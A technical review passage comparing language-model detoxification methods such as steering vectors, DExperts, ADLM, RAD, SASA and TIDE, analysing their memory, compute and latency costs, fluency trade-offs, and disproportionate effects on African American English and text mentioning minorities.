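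The steering strength needs the most care because its useful range can be narrow. When CausalDetox steered 18 heads of Mistral 7B at a strength of 2, the toxicity score was 0.289 and perplexity was 9.5. At a strength of 5, toxicity fell to 0.046, but perplexity rose to 71.8 and an automatic judge rated the text as barely coherent. The same strength had worked well for 36 heads of Llama 3 8B.

Ferrando de las Morenas et al. and Fereidouni et al. try many steering strengths and report the least toxic result within their limits. They apparently choose the strength on the same prompts that they use for the final score. Picking the best of many attempts this way makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new text. A developer can avoid this by choosing the strength on one set of prompts and measuring toxicity on another.

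## Counting memory, compute and delay

A developer trains or tunes a detoxification method once, then stores any extra weights for as long as the service runs. Generating each token may also take more arithmetic and more cache memory. Users notice only the delay, which often differs a lot from an estimate based on the amount of arithmetic.

### Speed and size in the ADLM paper

Kwak and colleagues measured how long each method took to generate 100 texts on one graphics card. The second column gives the total number of weights in all the language models that a method runs.

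| Method | Weights | Seconds per 100 texts | Time relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 124M | 3.56 | 1.0 |
| DAPT and attribute conditioning | 124M | 3.56 | 1.0 |
| ADLM | 131M | 5.45 | 1.5 |
| GeDi | 709M | 10.45 | 2.9 |
| DExperts | 372M | 23.99 | 6.7 |
| PPLM | 354M | 206.6 | 58 |

ADLM has about 6% more parameters than GPT-2 and takes 53% longer. Comparing it with GeDi and PPLM is less fair, because those two ran on GPT-2 medium and the others on the smallest GPT-2. Kwak and colleagues write that ADLM has a seventh of GeDi's parameters, but GeDi's 709M is only 5.4 times ADLM's 131M. A GeDi built from two of the smallest GPT-2s would have 248M.

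The paper's introduction doesn't match its speed table. It describes PPLM as 40 times slower than GPT-2, and GeDi and DExperts as equal to GPT-2 in speed. The factor of 40 would be right if unmodified GPT-2 medium took 5.2 seconds per 100 texts. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report the time. DExperts, however, ran on the smallest GPT-2 and took 6.7 times as long as the unmodified model.

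The DExperts time is odd. Running three equal models one after another should take three times as long as running one, or about 10.7 seconds, but DExperts took 24. GeDi's three passes per token require 8.6 times the arithmetic of the smallest GPT-2, yet it took only 2.9 times as long. Liu and colleagues found PPLM about 100 times slower than either method, but in this table it is only 20 times slower than GeDi and 9 times slower than DExperts.

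Disagreements this large probably come from the software. For example, a program that doesn't reuse cached keys and values has to process the whole text again for every new token, so generating 20 tokens after a 12-token prompt means processing 430 tokens instead of 31. The number of texts a program generates at once also has a big effect. The comparison between ADLM and unmodified GPT-2 is more trustworthy, since both presumably ran in the same program.

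### Where ADLM's slowdown comes from

A language model uses almost every weight once per token, so the number of multiplications per token is roughly the number of weights it uses. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks of about 7.1M weights each and an output layer of 38.6M weights, so it performs about 124M multiplications per token.

ADLM runs its projection block twice, once per attribute, and the output layer once more than usual:

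2 × 7.1M + 38.6M = 52.8M

That is 43% more work per token, fairly close to the measured 53%. Almost three quarters of the extra work comes from the output layer, which calculates a second logit for each of about 50,000 tokens. Calculating the toxic logits only for the few hundred tokens with a realistic chance of being chosen would remove nearly all of the output layer's extra work.

The projection block also needs its own key-value cache. It computes its keys and values from GPT-2's final hidden states, which are the same in both modes, so the modes can share one cache for everything except the attribute vector's key and value. This adds 1,536 numbers per token to the 18,432 that GPT-2 already stores, or 8%. Keeping a separate cache for each mode would add 17%.

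### The same calculation for a larger model

ADLM's relative cost shrinks as the base model grows. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks of about 218M weights and an output layer of 525M, so it needs about 7.5 billion multiplications per token. Two passes through an extra block and one through the output layer would add

2 × 218M + 525M = 961M

or about 13%. The reduction from 43% to 13% has two causes. Two extra blocks matter less beside 32 than beside 12, and the output layer accounts for only 7% of Llama's work, compared with 31% of GPT-2's.

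The next table extends the calculation to other methods. The weights of the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B take up 16 GB at 16 bits each, and its cache takes up 131 KB per token.

| Method | Extra weights | Extra arithmetic per token | Extra cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 8 KB | almost none | none |
| Projection with 1,024 directions | 8 MB | 0.1% | none |
| ADLM | 0.44 GB | 13% | 3% |
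| DExperts with two 1B models | 5 GB | 33% | 50% |
| DExperts with two 8B models | 32 GB | 200% | 200% |
| PPLM with ten rounds | almost none | about 4,000% | at least 100% |

These figures are estimates. The ADLM row assumes that one block would be enough to detoxify a model this large, which Kwak and colleagues didn't test. The row with 1B models assumes an expert and an anti-expert based on Llama 3.2 1B, which shares the larger model's vocabulary. PPLM's figure assumes that a backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward passes it retraces.

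DExperts needs 48 GB for weights alone if all three models are full-size, compared with 16 GB for the base model. Small experts can guide a large model, so there is little reason to use full-size ones. But even small experts have to process the whole conversation and keep their own caches.

Cache memory limits how many people one graphics card can serve at a time. Suppose a card has 80 GB of memory and every conversation is 10,000 tokens long. Once the weights are loaded, the card has room for about 49 conversations with unmodified Llama and about 47 with ADLM. With DExperts, it has room for about 30 using the small experts and only 8 using the full-size ones.

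### Methods that test each candidate token

The extra compute RAD and SASA need depends mainly on how many candidate tokens they score at each step. With the smallest GPT-2 as its reward model and 20 candidates, RAD adds about 1.7 billion multiplications per token. That is more than twice the compute of GPT-2 Large, the model RAD guided in its main test, but only 23% of the compute of Llama 3.1 8B. A reward model based on TinyLlama, which suits Llama 2's vocabulary better, would need about three times as much compute as Llama 2 7B. The variant by Troshin and colleagues avoids most of this extra compute by scoring all the candidates in one pass.

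Ko and colleagues describe SASA as lightweight, and it does need little storage. During generation it uses only one direction and one threshold, about as much data as a steering vector. But scoring 20 candidates takes 20 passes through the large model instead of one.

The effect on delay may be much smaller than twentyfold. A program can process the candidates together, and on a GPU with spare capacity, processing 20 tokens at once takes little longer than processing one. The pass for the chosen candidate also provides the hidden state needed for the next step. Ko and colleagues also suggest steering only once every few tokens, which would reduce computation further but leave more room for an insult to form between steering steps.

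### Measured cost of steering hidden states

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* reports the average time per token with and without subspace projection, leaving out the first token.

| Model | Unmodified | With projection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.45 ms | 16.94 ms | 3% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 16.14 ms | 16.61 ms | 3% |
| GPT-J 6B | 18.51 ms | 19.02 ms | 3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7.73 ms | 8.18 ms | 6% |

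The projection adds about half a millisecond regardless of the model's size. For Mistral 7B, it increases the arithmetic by only about 0.1%, so most of the delay probably comes from starting additional operations on the graphics card. If the strength is constant and no gate is involved, a developer could avoid the delay by multiplying the projection into the output weights once, which would give the same logits.

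The number of stored directions also creates a problem in the GPT-2 Medium test. The experiments used 1,024 directions for every model, but GPT-2 Medium's hidden states have only 1,024 dimensions. The directions therefore span the entire space, and the projection only shrinks every hidden state by 10%, whether or not it is toxic. This is probably why the method left GPT-2 Medium's toxicity almost unchanged.

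In a much larger model, a delay of half a millisecond is too small to detect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty on four H100 graphics cards, answering one request at a time. The model took 60.88 ms per token without steering and 60.62 ms with a constant steering vector. Two methods that steer only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary took 60.84 and 61.29 ms. The team attributes these differences to measurement noise, because they are about 1% at most and the constant vector was slightly faster than no steering. The property being steered shouldn't affect the speed, so the result should also apply to steering away from toxicity.

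Memory use rose from 141.7 to 142.0 GB. Herbster and colleagues attribute the extra 0.3 GB to the stored vector and its statistics, but a vector for this model takes up only 16 KB at 16 bits per number. Most of the increase is more likely temporary working memory.

Steering can still increase users' waiting time by making replies longer. When Herbster and colleagues steered the same model towards compassion, a strong constant vector increased the average reply from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens. At 61 ms per token, the full reply would take about 61 seconds instead of 22. The selective methods didn't lengthen replies, and the constant vector did so only at strengths above the recommended setting.

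### Measured cost of DExperts and TIDE

In the 2026 replication by Surana and colleagues, the smallest GPT-2 took 0.2 seconds to write 20 tokens, and DExperts took 2.0 seconds. They attribute the tenfold slowdown to running three models, combining their logits and reading more memory. Running three models would account for only a threefold slowdown, and combining logits takes very little arithmetic. As in the ADLM paper, much of the delay must come from how the program is written and may be avoidable.

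On ToxiGen, the average time rose from 2.0 to 3.2 seconds. The ToxiGen continuations could run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which alone would raise the time to 3.0 seconds. Longer prompts or ordinary variation could account for the remaining 0.2. Surana and colleagues interpret the rise as a double penalty, in which DExperts does more computation on difficult prompts and still produces more toxic text. But DExperts does the same calculations for each token whether or not the prompt is hateful.

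*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* gives the time per prompt for TIDE and RAD on the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Base model | TIDE, mean | TIDE, median | RAD, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.99 s | 3.25 s | 1.00 s |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.54 s | 2.25 s | 1.17 s |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.42 s | 1.63 s | 0.61 s |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.93 s | 1.96 s | 1.16 s |

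The reported maximum of 9 seconds for TIDE's search is an average. Half of the Llama prompts took 3.25 seconds or less, so the slower half must have averaged at least 14.7 seconds. TIDE also ran on vLLM, a program built for fast generation, while RAD ran in a separate toolkit, so the comparison may be biased in TIDE's favour.

The scorer can add further delay. With Llama, TIDE scores about 54 completions per prompt. At Perspective's standard quota of one request per second, the scoring would take nearly a minute. The researchers had a larger quota from Jigsaw. After Perspective closes, anyone using TIDE will have to run a scorer themselves, which removes the quota but uses memory and computing time.

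A delay also feels different depending on when it occurs. DExperts, ADLM and steering vectors slow down every token, but users can start reading immediately. TIDE delays the first word until its search finishes, and an output filter that checks the complete answer delays it until the whole answer has been generated and checked.

### What it costs to set up each method

Kwak and colleagues trained ADLM on a single graphics card, either an RTX 2080 Ti or a Quadro RTX 8000. They don't report the training time, but their settings allow a rough estimate. The Jigsaw comments contain 91M non-toxic and 10M toxic tokens. Duplicating the toxic comments to balance the classes gives about 182M tokens per pass, or 546M over three passes. Elastic weight consolidation requires two training runs.

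Each training token takes about 0.37 billion additions and multiplications. If the first run was as long as the second, training took about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in total. A graphics card that sustains 5 trillion operations per second would need 22 hours. If Kwak and colleagues had weighted the classes instead of duplicating comments, training would have taken a little over half as long.

The projection block sits above all of GPT-2's own blocks, so training it doesn't require sending gradients back through them. Training all of GPT-2's weights would take about twice as much arithmetic per token.

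The saving in memory would be greater for a large model. Standard training needs about 16 bytes for each weight it changes, to hold the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's records. Llama 3.1 8B would therefore need 128 GB, not counting the memory for the training texts. Training one extra block on top of the frozen model would need about 21 GB, including the copies that elastic weight consolidation requires. ADLM leaves all of GPT-2's weights frozen, but Ko and colleagues describe it as retraining the output layer, and *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* lists it among the methods that retrain the base model. Both descriptions make the set-up sound more demanding than it is.

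Methods that don't train a new network still need computation in advance. Building SASA's classifier takes one pass through the base model for each of 2 million comments. The token labelling in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* takes about 42,000 classifier calls, 21 for each of 2,000 continuations.

Computing a steering vector takes very little compute, but finding the right layer and strength may take much more. Herbster and colleagues tested all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. For one of their methods, they tried seven strengths at each layer on 112 honesty prompts, which produced 62,720 replies, and a language model with 120 billion weights graded them. If each reply had 200 tokens, generating them one at a time would take about nine days. Batching shortens this considerably, and they point out that later searches can be smaller, because the middle layers worked best in both of their models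 and the same range of strengths suited every property they tested. For example, trying three strengths at 20 layers with 40 prompts would take 2,400 replies.

A developer who can change the model's weights should also compare the compute that steering adds with the compute that fine-tuning needs. Fine-tuning takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, but afterwards the model runs at its original speed. A steering method that adds 13% to the arithmetic for each generated token therefore adds as much as fine-tuning needs after generating about 23 times as many tokens as the fine-tuning used. For a fine-tuning run on 1 million tokens, that is about 115,000 replies of 200 tokens, which a popular service could produce in a day. DPO needs somewhat more arithmetic because it also runs a frozen copy of the model, but the comparison is similar. For a busy service, fine-tuning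 will usually take less compute in the long run, unless steering adds almost none per token.

### Delay on a busy server

Herbster and colleagues measured one request at a time and say they make no claim about batched serving, in which a server generates tokens for many users at once. Most commercial services batch requests, which can change which methods are slow or need a lot of memory or compute.

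With a single request, a graphics card spends most of its time reading weights from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 TB per second. If the four cards take turns, each handling its own layers, reading the 141 GB of a 70B model takes at least 42 of the 61 ms per token. The processors are idle for much of that time, so a method can add a lot of arithmetic without much delay. When the server handles 50 requests together, it reads the weights once for all of them, so arithmetic takes up a larger share of the time. With enough requests, arithmetic limits the speed.

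For ADLM on Llama 3.1 8B, a program that processes both modes together has to read only about 3% more weights but does 13% more arithmetic. The slowdown might be close to 3% for a single user and closer to 13% on a full server. A steering vector should add little overhead in either case. Even if users need different strengths, the server only has to multiply the vector by a different number for each request.

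A full server would affect TIDE most. The TIDE paper counts each iteration as about one ordinary generation because the noisy copies of a prompt run as one batch. This is reasonable when the GPU would otherwise be idle. On a full server, the roughly 54 completions that TIDE generates for a difficult prompt take up capacity that could have served as many other requests. RAD and SASA have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because they score a separate set of candidates for each user's next token.

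A steering method's compatibility with fast serving software may affect delay as much as the computation it adds. TIDE changes only the input vectors, so it works with vLLM, a fast serving program, without modifying how the model runs. Herbster and colleagues changed the hidden states through hooks, pieces of code that interrupt the model's normal calculation, and used vLLM only for the model that graded the replies. If a steering method forces a developer to give up a program like vLLM, the added delay could be far greater than the half millisecond the steering itself takes.

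Long conversations also need separate tests, since most of the toxicity studies generated only 20 or 30 tokens from short prompts. DExperts must process a long prompt with all three models before producing the first token. ADLM adds less work because its projection block only computes keys and values for the earlier tokens. A fair comparison would run every method in the same serving program, with short and long prompts and one to several dozen simultaneous requests. It would report the wait for the first token separately from the time per later token, along with peak memory and total tokens per second.

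## Checking fluency, knowledge and unequal effects

Stronger detoxification usually makes text less fluent, so a developer needs to test each method at a range of strengths and compare methods at the same level of fluency. Average scores can also hide serious damage to some kinds of text, such as writing in a minority dialect.

### Comparing methods at equal perplexity

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, the paper on TIDE, reran several older methods on GPT-2 Large. It used the prompts and the temperature of 0.1 from TIDE's main test, and measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL.

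| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 4.18 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.580 | 4.18 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.53 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.159 | 6.25 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 7.21 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 7.46 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 8.72 |

RAD at β = 100 beats GeDi on this test because it has both lower toxicity and lower perplexity. When each method wins on only one measure, RAD's three settings help with the comparison because they show part of its trade-off between the two. On a straight line between RAD's first two settings, toxicity is about 0.207 at TIDE's perplexity of 5.53, compared with 0.156 for TIDE. RAD would need a perplexity of about 6.4 to match TIDE's toxicity. Some of TIDE's lead comes from its access to Perspective, which also scores the results.

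DeStein has the lowest toxicity and the highest perplexity, but the researchers ran it at only one strength. On AttaQ, a set of 1,402 adversarial questions, it compares well with strong steering by RAD. DeStein reached a toxicity of 0.055 at a perplexity of 5.8, while RAD at β = 300 reached 0.057 at 10.2. But on BOLD, whose harmless prompts rarely make the unmodified model toxic, DeStein raised perplexity from 4.80 to 7.22, while RAD at β = 50 raised it only to 4.83. In a product that receives mostly harmless prompts, DeStein's increase in perplexity would affect almost every reply.

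Perplexities in this rerun are comparable only within one base model, because the rerun scored each model's text with a larger model from the same family. Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 3.54 and Qwen3 4B had 4.28, which would make Llama the more fluent. When Qwen3 14B scored both, the order reversed, with 4.46 for Llama and 4.09 for Qwen. The researchers trust the first ranking because a reference model tends to give lower perplexities to text from its own family. However, that ranking compares a score from a 70B Llama with one from an 8B Qwen, and the two use different tokenisers, so it doesn't show which model's text is more fluent.

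### Why SASA and DExperts did so badly

SASA hardly reduced toxicity in the rerun, although Ko and colleagues had found large reductions. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* attributes the weak result to the low temperature, which concentrates nearly all the probability on one token, so SASA's adjustment is too small to change which token is chosen.

Suppose an insult has a logit 2 higher than a harmless word. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 increases the gap to 20. If SASA gives the insult a π value of 0.45 and the harmless word 0.55, a β of 50 raises the harmless word by 5 relative to the insult, which is enough to overcome a gap of 2 but not 20. RAD's rewards can differ more because they don't have to add up to 1 across the candidates. With rewards of 0.2 and 0.9, the same β raises the harmless word by 35. This assumes the program applies the temperature before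 the adjustment. In the opposite order, the temperature would magnify both the gap and the adjustment, so SASA would keep its relative strength.

In the researchers' test at a temperature of 1, SASA with β = 50 lowered GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity from 0.912 to 0.501, at a perplexity of 11.5. RAD lowered it further, to 0.401, at a perplexity of 11.3.

TIDE's advantage is also less clear at this temperature. On GPT-2 Large, it reached a toxicity of 0.324 at a perplexity of 14.0, which is higher than RAD's perplexity at any tested setting. RAD's strongest setting gave 0.366 at 12.2. If that trend continued, RAD would reach about 0.30 at TIDE's perplexity, but the trend would probably flatten, leaving the two methods roughly level. On Qwen3 4B, TIDE kept a large lead.

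The paper doesn't explain the poor result for DExperts, which had been among the strongest methods in Liu and colleagues' 2021 comparison. Its perplexity hardly changed, so the experts probably rarely changed which word was chosen. If the program applied the temperature of 0.1 before nucleus sampling, DExperts may often have had only one token left to choose from. A ranking at 0.1 may not hold at 1, so a developer should test at the temperature the product will use.

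### ADLM's fluency on toxic prompts

Kwak and colleagues report perplexity for continuations of toxic prompts, which are the hardest to continue both politely and naturally.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.88 | 59 |
| DExperts | 0.32 | 96 |
| ADLM | 0.12 | 160 |
| ADLM without elastic weight consolidation | 0.08 | 192 |
| GeDi | 0.17 | 201 |

ADLM beats GeDi on both toxicity and fluency. It is less toxic than DExperts but less fluent, so the table doesn't show which has the better trade-off. Kwak and colleagues varied the strength of ADLM but not of DExperts. A stronger DExperts might match ADLM's toxicity at a perplexity below 160.

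They argue that a higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse text. The argument has some force. On the web, abuse often follows abuse, so a reference model will find a civil reply to a toxic prompt surprising even if a good writer produced it. But the same applies to DExperts. When Kwak and colleagues calculated the increase in perplexity only on non-toxic continuations, it was 53% for DExperts and 109% for ADLM. Avoiding abuse therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. (Their main text describes the 109% as an increase over DExperts, but 160 is only 67% higher than 96.)

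Kwak and colleagues also attribute most of the increase to incoherent text that the model writes to avoid toxic language. That undermines their argument, since incoherence is a loss of quality. In their ethical impact statement, they acknowledge that ADLM may respond to toxic prompts with incoherent text and be less fluent than the original model.

The main evidence for the quality of ADLM's output is a study in which 45 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and a school, were shown 20 prompts with one continuation each from ADLM, DExperts and GeDi. On scales from 1 to 5, ADLM scored 3.60 for grammar, 3.39 for overall fluency and 3.00 for coherence with the topic. Its grammar and fluency ratings were significantly higher than those of the other two methods, while coherence didn't differ significantly.

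The study supports the claim that ADLM writes at least as well as DExperts and GeDi, but it can't show that detoxification preserved quality, because it didn't include unmodified GPT-2. The absolute scores are also low. On the coherence scale, a 3 meant that the text was on a similar topic but not fluent, and Kwak and colleagues describe ADLM's overall fluency as weak. They drew the 20 prompts from a set in which only half are toxic, so perhaps ten were toxic prompts, for which ADLM's perplexity is highest. Even with 45 raters, so few texts per method can't establish how the methods would do on other prompts.

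The toxicity ratings are less reassuring than the automatic scores. ADLM had the best average, 2.24, but this is closer to 3 ("felt toxic") than to 1 ("not toxic at all"). The raters saw each prompt beside its continuation, and a hostile prompt may have influenced their ratings even though they were told to rate only the continuation.

A measure of variety can't resolve the question either, because incoherent text can be as varied as coherent text. Relative to length, ADLM's texts contained about as many distinct word pairs as GPT-2's (0.89 against 0.88), which shows only that the model isn't repeating itself.

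### Whether the model still understands toxic language

A detoxified model may still need to recognise abuse, for example to summarise a threatening email or explain why a word is offensive. General exams such as MMLU, on which GAPS lowered Gemma 3 4B's score only slightly, don't test this ability.

The clearest evidence of lost knowledge comes from filtering the training data. Welbl and colleagues trained a model only on documents that Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.05 or lower, which left 22% of the original corpus. The model's perplexity on the least toxic documents was about 19% higher than that of a model trained on the full corpus, and on toxic documents it was about 2.5 times as high. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 34.9%, compared with 50.1% for the model trained on the full corpus.

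The filtered model's hidden states also contained less usable information about toxicity. A classifier using them had an F1 score of 0.73 instead of 0.78 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). SASA and ADLM both depend on this information, so heavy filtering before training could make later steering less accurate.

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so it should do less harm to the model's knowledge of toxic concepts than methods that do. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B against toxic features and asked it about toxic concepts. It answered coherently, apart from certain toxic words that the steering had altered. However, they steered only selected tokens, which reduced toxicity less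 than LM-Steer or DPO did, so stronger steering might do more damage.

### Changes in style that perplexity misses

Perplexity combines everything unexpected about a text into one number. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific changes in text from three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used ordinary steering vectors to change how the models answered 8,284 questions from 11 datasets. The vectors targeted attitudes and behaviours such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards, not toxicity.

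To find out what else steering had changed, Adarsh and colleagues had a language model compare 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers. They reduced its 1,028 suggestions to 26 features, such as formality, ambiguity and use of evidence. The judge then scored each feature as absent, moderate or strong. A person also scored 120 pairs, and the researchers kept the 15 features on which the person and the judge agreed well enough about the direction of change.

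Of the 495 tests, one for each combination of three models, 11 datasets and 15 features, 424 (86%) showed a statistically significant shift. Ambiguity increased significantly in 94% of its tests, contradiction in 91% and metaphor in 76%. Other changes were less consistent. Formality fell in 46% of its tests and rose in 30%, while the use of evidence fell in 49% and rose in 33%.

Large samples can make small shifts statistically significant, so the 86% doesn't mean that most answers changed a lot. For ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor, though, the shifts were fairly consistent across pairs of answers. Perplexity didn't predict any of the features well. Its highest correlation was 0.38, with the amount of context that Qwen gave.

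Steering away from toxicity may have milder side effects. Some of the vectors in this study pushed chat models towards positions that their training discourages, such as condoning physical force, and that conflict may well make a model contradict itself. A vector that discourages insults pushes in the same direction as the training. The test also used constant vectors, some of them strong, so a gated method might change the style of harmless text less. But the results give developers who steer against toxicity a good reason to measure formality, evidence and contradiction directly.

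Adarsh and colleagues also tried to correct six of the features by adding a second vector. They selected answers in which a feature had gone from absent to strong or the reverse, then increased the strength of the correction until it worked or they ran out of settings. This restored the original score in 78% of cases, and in about 93% of those successful cases the model still preferred the answer that the first vector had promoted. A person read 484 of the corrected answers and found that 74% were free of obvious defects and 16% contained repetition. A live product would need some way to detect which answers require correction.

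### Dialect and mentions of minorities

Detoxification may harm some writers much more than others. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar, including double negatives such as "ain't nobody". More than 30 million people speak it, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Toxicity classifiers often mistake AAE for abuse.

Part of the error comes from the people who label the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes 2019 research by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English (AAE). When Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's probable dialect, they labelled fewer of the tweets as offensive.

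A second cause is the choice of texts. Abusive comments often target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately in the toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues note that an early version of Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. They also cite evidence that Perspective misses a lot of hate directed at marginalised groups, so the same people can have their harmless comments flagged while abuse against them is missed.

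Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether language models inherit these errors. They used Jigsaw comments as training data to detoxify GPT-2 medium with DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten samples. They then measured how well the models predicted non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English, the same tweets reworded in AAE, and tweets that mentioned minorities.

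PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. Perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English without GeDi, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's highest tested strengths. That ratio measures how strongly GeDi avoids words that AAE speakers use, not how much worse its generated text is.

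To measure quality more directly, Xu and colleagues had the models continue 50 prompts in each dialect. Crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from unmodified GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but their quality ratings were consistently lower on the AAE prompts, especially for staying on topic. Raters chose GeDi's continuation as more on-topic half as often for AAE prompts as for the others. In one example, GeDi continued an AAE tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

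Fifty prompts are a small sample, and raters who don't know AAE may have misjudged some of the continuations. But the perplexity results, which don't depend on raters, support the same conclusion.

Xu and colleagues expect the same problem in any method that learns from biased labels. That would include ADLM, which trains on the same kind of Jigsaw comments. If its toxic mode has learned to associate AAE with abuse, ADLM will suppress AAE words along with insults. Duplicating the toxic comments to balance the classes would also duplicate any that annotators mislabelled. Kwak and colleagues didn't test ADLM on dialects.

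### Why a small change in perplexity can hide a large bias

Welbl and colleagues found similar effects when they filtered training data. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions more for text about women. Among the ethnic groups they compared, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering also worsened predictions more for AAE tweets than for tweets in white-aligned English.

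They warn that the absence of such a gap doesn't prove that a method is fair, and give a proof for output filters. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε and has the model try again after each rejection. The probability of any text can then fall by at most a factor of ε. Spread over a text of n tokens, the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, can rise by no more than

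−ln(ε) / n

A filter might accept only 1% of texts about female actors but all other texts. For a 100-token text, the loss per token would rise by at most ln(100) / 100 = 0.046, so perplexity would rise by less than 5%. But texts about female actors could become up to 100 times rarer in the output. To detect this, a developer has to generate text and count how often each group appears.

### False alarms after strong detoxification

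As a model becomes less toxic, false alarms make up a growing share of the texts that a classifier flags. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 20% of a model's texts are toxic, 80% of the flagged texts are toxic, but if 1% are toxic, only 14% of the flagged texts are.

Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human ratings. They collected 300 texts from each version of their model, favoring those with high Perspective scores, and had at least three people rate each text. Average human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, people judged most texts scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the texts from the most heavily filtered model that Perspective scored above 0.5. Lowering the score further could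 therefore remove mentions of gay people without removing much abuse.

The scorer can also create an apparent difference between dialects. With tweets as prompts, Perspective gave the unfiltered model a toxicity probability of 0.72 for African American English (AAE) and 0.59 for white-aligned English. After heavy filtering, the figures were 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters found little difference between the dialects in either model. For the unfiltered model, their average toxicity ratings were 0.11 with AAE prompts and 0.10 with white-aligned English prompts. Each average came from only 100 texts, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

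Such errors also affect comparisons between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A detoxified model could look safe in Hindi mainly because the scorer rates Hindi insults too low.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Replacing Perspective doesn't remove the dialect problem. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, the classifier used in the original version of Detoxify. On average, it scored AAE text 1.8 times as high for toxicity as standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for identity hate. These ratios suggest that a developer who switches to Detoxify should first check it on dialects, though they don't show how many harmless texts cross the 0.5 threshold.

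Language models used as judges have a similar bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated speakers of AAE as more toxic, by 0.091 on average. Most of the study's tests of individual models and traits weren't statistically significant, so the size of the bias in any one model is uncertain. Still, averaging the scores of several judges doesn't cancel the bias, because nearly all the models erred in the same direction.

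Chat models also favour standard English when nobody has steered them against toxicity. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open chat models with 14 to 70 billion weights. They preferred standard continuations even after a passage in AAE, and double negatives triggered this preference most strongly. A steering vector can reduce this bias as well as cause it. Steering with a dialect direction improved the models' match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative did, and largely preserved their fluency in standard English.

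Earlier stages of training probably contribute to these unequal effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises evidence that African American English (AAE) makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because quality and toxicity filters remove it. It also cites a finding that reward models, which score responses during preference training, are about 4% less accurate on AAE text and often give standard English higher scores.

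By contrast, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B stripped of its safeguards gave simpler explanations in response to AAE than the ordinary model did, scoring 11% higher for reading ease. The researchers take this as a sign that safeguards reduce the model's tendency to adapt its style to dialect. But the comparison covers only responses to AAE, so the gap between dialects may not have grown if the altered model also wrote more simply for everyone else.

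None of these newer studies measures how steering a model away from toxicity changes how it handles dialects. The closest evidence is still the 2021 experiments, which used GPT-2 medium and older methods. A current test could give a chat model the same requests in AAE and standard English, with steering off and at several strengths. Readers who know AAE would rate the replies for toxicity, relevance and tone. The main result would be the change in the gap in ratings between the dialects as steering gets stronger, since an unsteered chat model already has a gap.

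## Testing whether dialogue stays good

Most of the tests so far score a model's continuation of a sentence without considering the sentence it continues. A chatbot's reply also has to make sense as a response to the user. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user talks about trying to steal people's belongings in the park. BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook released in 2020, replied "That sounds like a lot of fun" and asked whether the user had any pets. A toxicity classifier applied only to the reply would give it a low toxicity score.

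A good reply is relevant, holds the user's interest, fits what the chatbot said earlier and doesn't endorse abuse. Detoxification can make replies worse in any of these ways without raising the toxicity score. For example, a method might make a chatbot more polite mainly by making it vaguer.

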